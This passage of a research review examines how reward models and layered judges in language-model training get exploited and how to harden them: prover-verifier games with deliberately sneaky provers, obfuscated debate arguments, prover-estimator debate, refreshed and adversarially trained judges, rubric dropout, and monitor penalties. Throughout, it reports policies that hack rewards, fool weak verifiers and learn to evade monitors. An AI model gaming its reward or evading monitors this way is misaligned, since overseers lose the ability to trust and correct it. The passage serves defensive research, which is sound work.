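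This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' control run, where rewarding correct answers caused much less trouble, but the two studies measured different things. Kirchner and colleagues combined people's mistakes on right and wrong solutions, so part of the decline may come from people rejecting correct solutions they couldn't follow. The studies also used different tasks and time limits. In both, a reward that ignored clarity did nothing to keep the policy's answers easy to check.

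To keep solutions clear, the team also trained the model (the "prover") against a much smaller judge (the "verifier"). The verifier learns from solutions labelled correct or wrong using the answer key. The prover uses the same weights for two roles, helpful and sneaky. In both, it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but these must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. After each round, the team trained a new verifier on a mixture that included solutions from earlier provers, so that it learned to recognise misleading solutions like theirs.

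As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier, and the ones it found had fewer obvious mistakes. In one, the only flaw was that the prover had turned a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation.

GPT-4 then scored the validity of each part of these solutions. The average score rose over the rounds, as it would if more of each solution was sound, but the lowest-scoring part still got a very low score, so GPT-4 apparently still detected the flaw. This suggests that a stronger critic can easily find flaws that a weak verifier struggles to detect, though the scores don't measure how often it does. The sneaky prover was also an unusually hard test, because it had an answer key and was rewarded specifically for being wrong.

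Over the rounds, people became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, so it is weaker evidence than Wen and colleagues' results.

The helpful prover was as easy for people to check as the starting model and considerably more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model trained only on correct answers, and the team calls this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest a developer might avoid some of it by letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn its work into a clear explanation.

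Results depended on the size of the verifier. Most successful runs used verifiers pretrained with about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's computing power. With 1/10,000 of that computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust. The team suspects that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

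### Errors that nobody can locate

In all these examples, someone who knew where to look could have pointed out the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a harder case, called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is so long that neither can find the faulty step.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it must have no prime factors at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But knowing which one would help to find the factors, and the example assumes that neither debater can find them.

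The dishonest debater can then keep splitting each range in two. If only one of the final claims is false and the honest debater has to guess which half to challenge each time, their chance of reaching the false claim after 20 splits is about one in a million. If they miss it, the debate ends on a true claim, and the dishonest debater appears to have been right.

The judge can't solve this by distrusting every long argument. Suppose an honest debater gives a long, correct argument, and the opponent says it must contain an error but can't say where. The judge sees much the same debate as in the dishonest case, because almost every step of the dishonest argument is also correct when checked.

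Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that proofs about testing for primes are much easier to check than factoring, so failing to find an error in those proofs means more. But they found that people could construct less recognisable arguments of the same kind for all the physics questions they studied, including problems about icebergs and a train on a circular track.

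To build these arguments, the debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They assert the claim in support of the answer, then repeat the process with new claims. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, there is about a 0.1% chance that ten such claims are all true. About five will be false, so the debater has plenty of false premises to reason from but doesn't know which claims they are.

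A debater therefore doesn't need to know where the error is to benefit from it. The same could be true of a policy in training, because an argument with a false step would earn reward whenever the critic missed that step. So far, this is a prediction based on debates between people who built the arguments deliberately.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if it is still short enough for random checks to find a single error, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make the conclusion wrong.

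### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, build on the idea of robust arguments. Their protocol doesn't ask the critic to find the error. The critic, which they call the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The other player, the prover, has to show where those estimates are wrong:

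1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of true and false is.
4. The protocol compares these with the estimate for the original claim and scores both players.
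5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that subclaim.
6. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

The prover's reward in each round is

weight × direction × (outcome − estimate),

where the direction is +1 if the prover said the estimate was too low, −1 if it said too high and 0 if it said about right. The outcome is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Before the last round, the protocol decides this by drawing at random from the estimator's new probabilities. In the last round, the judge's ruling is the outcome. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small starting reward if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first estimate.

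Suppose the prover supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can identify it. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and reports that exactly one is false, so it can reject the conclusion without naming the error. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and claims that the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average gain of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Claiming that the estimate is too high also averages zero. The prover could gain on average only if it could predict better than the estimator which subclaims were true.

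### What the protocol proves and what it leaves out

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick on an honest argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one. The estimator again gives each a 90% chance of being true and reports that one is false. It therefore rejects a true conclusion, although each estimate is off by only 0.1.

How much such small errors matter depends on the argument's stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being assigned the wrong truth value, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. A small ρ means the argument is robust. When ten steps are all necessary, ρ is 10. If the claim is that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 do, overturning ten of the 40 would remove the majority. Picking the ten at random would give each favourable study only a one in four chance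 of being overturned, yet the conclusion would always change, so ρ is 4.

The protocol multiplies the weight by ρ each round, so an honest prover can recover its earlier losses when the estimator's numbers finally contradict each other or the judge's ruling. For a ρ-stable argument with correct subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument, against any estimator. Against any given prover, they prove that there is an estimator that limits its expected reward to

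share of questions the prover answers correctly ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error that the estimator can reduce by doing more computation. A prover that is always wrong therefore earns at most η.

The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't require stability, but the protocol rejects a true answer if the prover has only an unstable argument for it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) points out that these rejections don't produce false answers but would make the protocol much less useful if they were common. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because they need every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

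The estimator's computation also grows very quickly with q, the number of subclaims per round. It includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so the researchers treat q as a small constant. The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be small. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 5, it is 1/4,096, so detecting it during training would take many debates.

The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it doesn't give a practical way to find one. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly comparing the estimator's outputs with the true answers, which nobody has for the hard questions that debate is meant for. It also doesn't show whether ordinary training would find such an estimator.

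In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post about the protocol, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain that an argument with enough independent pieces of evidence can be put in a stable form, but they leave open how often real questions have such evidence. In the comments, Barnes praised the proof but argued that it doesn't solve the original examples, because the difficulty was always to tell honest long arguments from dishonest ones. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. This seems right, and it means the protocol protects against obfuscated arguments partly by giving up on some honest ones.

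Barnes also objected that the definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors accumulate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since found an error in that definition and corrected both it and the main theorem in a version dated July 2026. The new definition allows an argument that needs all of its q steps, but ρ then equals q, so the difference in reward between honest and dishonest provers is no larger than if the critic had picked subclaims at random.

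The theory also assumes that the prover and estimator have similar knowledge and ability, as Irving explained when a reader asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is. A much stronger prover could guide the debate in ways the estimator couldn't defend against. The protocol therefore suits a policy and critic built from the same model, and is less useful when the critic is weaker than the policy.

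### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator with this protocol. Both started from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The questions came from the same collection of long passages that Wen and colleagues used, and larger commercial models acted as the final judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on the judge's labels for the subclaims. They trained the prover with GRPO, rewarding it for finding poor estimates and for subclaims that led to correct answers.

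Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the error in its probabilities kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model was very small. The paper's abstract can be misleading when it describes players that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settle into uninformative strategies, because a prover that has barely changed hasn't learned to exploit anything.

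The training schedule may be part of the reason. The main run lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the prover once every five, so the prover was updated at most 20 times. By comparison, the policies of Lyu and colleagues took dozens of steps to exploit even planted flaws. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, with similar results. The largest run took four days for 120 iterations.

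The models also lacked abilities that the theory assumes, such as an honest prover's ability to break a claim into relevant subclaims and answer them correctly. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout. Probabilities that are always near 50% can't show whether using probabilities helps against hidden errors.

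Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the protocol, but they argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. The evidence for a structural failure is weak, because small models, short runs and noisy labels could all produce the same result. The experiment does show that rewards based on the theory aren't enough to make these models learn the game, which is consistent with a proof that doesn't show how to find a good estimator.

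The experiment also didn't test obfuscation. The debates were shallow, none of the problems contained a deliberately hidden flaw, and the researchers didn't measure whether errors became harder to find. They propose making the judge's labels reliable, checking that the subclaims make sense, and training the estimator by itself before the two players train together. They would test the protocol on long arguments with hidden flaws only after those steps.

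## What makes layered judges harder to exploit?

Continually correcting judges with trusted labels as the policy changes makes them harder to exploit. Other remedies, such as varying the grading criteria or penalising suspected hacking, mostly slow exploitation down. These methods work best on flaws that only some judges have, and do much less about errors that all the judges share. Lyu and colleagues suggest screening judges before training by measuring exposure, but a policy can develop new behaviours later, so judges may also need protection during training.

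### Updating the judge as the policy changes

A frozen judge always has the same flaws, so a trick that works once will keep working. Repeatedly retraining the judge on correct labels may fix a flaw before the policy learns to rely on it.

Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, compared frozen and refreshed models using a policy that generates a whole answer together rather than one token at a time. The policy starts with random numbers that represent the answer, refines them over many steps, and turns them into words only at the end. A program then checks the answer, but its result doesn't show how to change the numbers. The team therefore trained a value network to predict from a half-finished answer whether it would pass. They call this network a critic, in the older sense of a model that estimates reward. Training adjusts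 the policy to raise the network's prediction.

One task was to make 24 from four numbers, which the policy could do 44.0% of the time at the start:

| Value network during training | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Output layers retrained | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| Whole network retrained | 49.7% | 49.3% |

With the frozen network, the policy's true success rate on the training batch fell from 78% at iteration 250 to 0% by iteration 1,500. Over the same period, the predicted log odds of success rose from about 3 (95% probability) to over 80 (near certainty). Giving the network more training before freezing it didn't prevent the collapse.

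To refresh the network, the team had the policy finish 32 new answers after every update, checked them with the program, and retrained the output layers on recent results. Every ten updates, they tested how well the network separated recent successes from failures and gave it extra training if its AUC was below 0.9. The value network, including its initial training, took about 16% of the computation on this task and 42% on Sudoku.

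A text judge gives the policy much less information, because it only scores answers the policy has already written. The value network shows the policy which way to change every number in its draft, which can lead it to flaws that ordinary sampling would rarely reach. The fall from 78% to 0% shows what strong optimization can do to a frozen model, but a text judge may fail more slowly. Han and colleagues did not test learned rewards or natural-language tasks.

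Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Cooper* with a judge that reads text. The judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that was given the correct answer to each math problem. To update it, they used a rule-based checker to pick out one of the policy's correct solutions and had another model rewrite that solution to reach a wrong answer. They then trained the judge to score the original above the rewrite. In a separate test, the checker accepted only 63% of right answers, but 96% of the answers it accepted were right, so it was a good source of correct examples.

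The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | Frozen judge | Refreshed judge | Checker alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.9% | 38.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 38.5% | 24.8% | 42.7% | 42.2% |

With the frozen judge, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 as its accuracy collapsed. With the refreshed judge, reward stayed around 0.5. The refreshed judge's accuracy on a public test hardly changed during training, so the updates didn't make it much better at grading ordinary answers. They may have fixed flaws that the test doesn't measure, or changed the judge too quickly for the policy to exploit any one flaw.

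However, the policies did almost as well with the checker alone. Refreshing a judge therefore makes more sense when the developer can't get a correct label for every answer, for example if experts can grade only a few each day.

Updating a judge without trusted labels can make it worse. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning outside language models, points out that a reward model that keeps learning from a flawed reward would learn the flaw. A meta-judge could supply labels, but the judge would inherit the meta-judge's errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead lets the reward model adapt to the policy's internal states, which differed between hacking and ordinary answers. That difference might not last if training changes how the policy represents its answers.

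Refreshing mainly protects the weakest judge. It should also correct a judge that has grown lenient, if the labels come from a trusted source. But it can't correct mistakes that are also in the labels, so wrong answers that the experts or the checker miss would still earn reward.

### Training judges on their own failures

Developers can also look for a judge's flaws before training a policy exposes them. Zhao and colleagues did this after a judge had rewarded their policy for nearly empty answers. They sampled 20,000 problems from an existing set of 160,000 training examples for judges, had a model write a new solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually introduces a solution without solving anything. They labelled these fragments as wrong, added them to the original examples, and fine-tuned judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

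The new judges rejected nearly all the empty answers in the tests, although none of those exact answers had appeared among the fragments. On one set of general reasoning questions, the larger judge still accepted about 5% of some kinds of empty answer, while a judge trained on only the original examples accepted more than 10% of some kinds. The extra wrong examples didn't make the smaller judge too strict. Its agreement with human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

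Zhao and colleagues found a simpler change that also made judges much harder to fool. They left the question out of the judge's prompt, so the judge only had to compare the policy's answer with the correct one. Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, didn't reliably help. Leaving out the question works only when the judge has a correct answer, which rules out most tasks that need layered judges.

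The fragments make the judge less likely to accept one kind of bad answer. A policy may then find another kind that the judge accepts, as it did in two of the runs where Lyu and colleagues patched a flaw.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated the search for flaws. They trained an attacker, a separate language model, to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. If the target model scores an answer above the average for that prompt, the attacker's reward is

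target model's score − λ × second model's score,

with λ set to 8, 10 or 12. If the target's score is too low, the attacker gets a large penalty.

Human judges found that the attacks succeeded 79% to 100% of the time against three leading reward models, meaning that the model scored a worse answer above a better one. To harden a reward model, the team added about 1,000 successful attacks to its training data, each paired with an ordinary answer labelled as better, and trained a new model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attacker could no longer find successful attacks.

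Policies trained against the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that hacking started later. Two rounds raised total compute from 224 to 672 GPU hours. Adding many more attacks made the policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to each other.

The experiment also helps explain why penalising disagreement within an ensemble has limited value. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with true quality on ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful for finding very bad answers, but that penalising it throughout policy training may add noise.

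The attacker can't find errors that both reward models share. Suppose λ is 10 and the target gives a bad answer a score of 2. If the second model scores it −2, the attacker's reward is 2 − 10 × (−2) = 22. If the second model also scores it 2, the reward is 2 − 10 × 2 = −18, and the attacker learns to avoid such answers. The hardened model therefore keeps the shared errors, and a policy trained against it can still find them.

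### Changing the criteria at each step

Many judges score answers against a fixed list of criteria, called a rubric. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns reward at every training step, and on every prompt with a similar criterion.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes some of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step, usually about 30% or 50% of them. The reward uses the same remaining criteria for all 16 answers to a prompt, so the policy can still learn from comparing them. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, which grades the whole rubric anyway.

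To measure hacking, the team graded the policy's answers to new prompts every 20 steps with both the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much and was not used in training. They tracked the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected, which they call overclaiming.

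A large gap between the two judges' scores may reflect hacking or just a stricter judge, but a constant difference in strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72% and the gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points.

The table shows results for a policy with 8 billion parameters. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

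| Questions | Criteria dropped | Stronger judge's peak score | Stronger judge's later score | Gap between judges (points) | Criteria overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 | 40.4% |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 | 37.3% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and by 16.4 points with it.

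The mathematics suggests a reason. Let w be the weight of a criterion and δ the amount by which an answer beats its group's average on that criterion. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, then before GRPO divides by the standard deviation,

average advantage = (1 − f) × sum of wδ

variance of the advantage = f(1 − f) × sum of w²δ².

Suppose every weight is 1 and f is 0.5. One answer beats its group by 0.8 on a single criterion, and another beats its group by 0.2 on each of four criteria. Both have an average advantage of 0.4, but the standard deviation is 0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second. A trick aimed at one criterion therefore gives the policy a noisier signal, so the policy should learn the trick more slowly. The trick still has a positive average advantage, which would explain why the decline continued. Yang and colleagues offer the variance argument only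 as intuition, and their experiments don't establish it as the cause.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words. If three criteria cover the same requirement, dropping each one independently with 50% probability removes all three only 12.5% of the time. The team also tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes the whole requirement 50% of the time. In the six reported comparisons, this raised the stronger judge's later score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

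The team ran nearly every setup only once, so some of these gains may be due to chance. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. With independent dropout, it scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, compared with 23.2% without dropout. Dropping similar criteria together gave 25.1% and 25.9%. The gain of 7 points on science questions is larger than this variation, but most of the medical gains aren't.

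Dropping too many criteria also did harm. When about 60% were dropped, the larger policy later scored 27.7% on medical questions, slightly below the baseline, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover everything that mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers led to an even lower score of 27.0%.

Criterion dropout does more to prevent a policy from exploiting individual criteria than from exploiting the judge itself. If a confident tone makes the judge more lenient on every criterion, that tone will raise the reward no matter which criteria remain.

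### Penalising suspected hacking

A second judge can also look for signs of hacking and take reward away from suspicious answers. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy in three settings. A programming task had a loophole in its tests, a medical chat rewarded the policy for agreeing with patients, and a biography task rewarded extra detail even at the expense of accuracy. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

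On the programming task, a simple penalty from a 235-billion-parameter judge gave little protection. Most runs still ended in hacking, and the trained policy solved only 12.7% of the test problems, slightly more than before training.

Artificial judges that erred at random and were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real judges whose accuracy before training was similar or higher. The team made the artificial judges by randomly flipping some of the true labels.

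The rewards on the programming task help explain why. A solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and a penalty cost 3 points. When hacking began to spread, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. With a judge that is right 90% of the time,

average reward for hacking = 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

average reward for an honest attempt = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

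Honest attempts earn more than hacks as long as the judge catches at least 75% of the hacks. An artificial judge errs at random, which gives the policy no pattern to exploit, so the judge's detection rate stays the same. But a real judge makes systematic errors, and the policy can learn to exploit them until the detection rate falls below 75% and hacking earns more.

In the three runs that the team checked with other judges, the real judge's accuracy fell by 43%. Three judges from other model families, which had played no part in training, lost 30% to 34% on the same policies' answers. Replacing the second judge with one of these after training would therefore have exposed only some of the hacking.

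All four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones were generally harder to exploit. The best result came with GLM 5.1 as the judge, when the policy solved 19.4% of the problems.

Larger penalties and lower thresholds for suspicion reduced hacking more, but they also gave the policy a stronger incentive to evade the second judge. In one setup with large penalties, 40% of runs ended with the policy giving only wrong answers. Easier problems reduced hacking without this risk. Without a second judge, the policy learned to hack in every run on the hardest problems and in 60% of runs on the easiest. This fits the results of Lyu and colleagues, whose policy exploited planted flaws only on hard problems.

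Wong and colleagues then combined a stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier problems in the other two settings. Compared with runs that had no second judge, hacking fell by 23.2 percentage points in the medical chat and 86.2 points in the biographies. In the medical chat, it fell to about the rate for a policy trained without the loophole, which was still above zero. The researchers stress that no method in the study eliminated hacking without hurting performance.

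The researchers knew the loopholes and had labelled examples for setting the judge's threshold. In a real training run, developers may not know what to look for. A second judge can protect a weaker first judge, but the bad answers that earn the policy the most reward will still be those that both judges miss. The penalty may therefore push the policy towards answers that are harder to criticise.

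### Learning from critiques without rewarding them

A critique can also help the policy without affecting its reward. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, used a weaker model's critiques to guide revisions, then trained the policy to write as if it had already read the critique. They call the method on-policy critique distillation:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a question, and the weaker model criticises each one.
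2. The policy revises each answer after reading the critique.
3. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a separate check for relevance and usefulness.
4. The policy rereads its original answer with the critique in its prompt and gives a probability for every possible next token. Training brings its probabilities without the critique closer to these.

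The critic can help without knowing the answer. In the picture problem, it could suggest checking the last sum. The policy could then find the right total itself and, after enough examples, learn to check such sums without a prompt.

The team tried the method on instruction following, measured by IFEval, and on difficult science questions from GPQA:

| Policy and critic (parameters) | Test | Before training | Best result | Last result |
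|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 14 billion and 3.8 billion | IFEval | 61.6% | 68.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion and 1.7 billion | GPQA | 38.2% | 42.7% | 39.3% |

The gain on instruction following lasted, but most of the gain on science questions disappeared by the end of training. The science test had only 121 questions, and the researchers found the best result by checking the test repeatedly.

Misleading critiques can cancel the benefit. In a separate experiment without training, the researchers gave the 14-billion-parameter policy 16 attempts at each GPQA question. At least one attempt was right on 83.8% of questions without critiques and on 90.4% when the policy revised each answer after its own critique. The researchers then reused a single critique for all 16 answers to a question. The figure was 92.4% when they chose a critique that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, where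 one existed, and 83.3% when they chose one that had made a right answer wrong. The experiment had no control in which the policy revised its answers without a critique, so some of the benefit may come from having a second try.

This method keeps the critic frozen, so the critic isn't rewarded for spurious critiques that persuade a judge and can't learn to collude with the policy. But the method still needs a reliable way to choose which critiques to keep. Jin and colleagues used known answers, and an outside validator could do the same for claims it can check. If a judge chose instead, it might keep some critiques because they made a wrong answer more convincing. The pressure on that judge would probably be weaker than in reinforcement learning, because the training doesn't directly maximise the judge's score.
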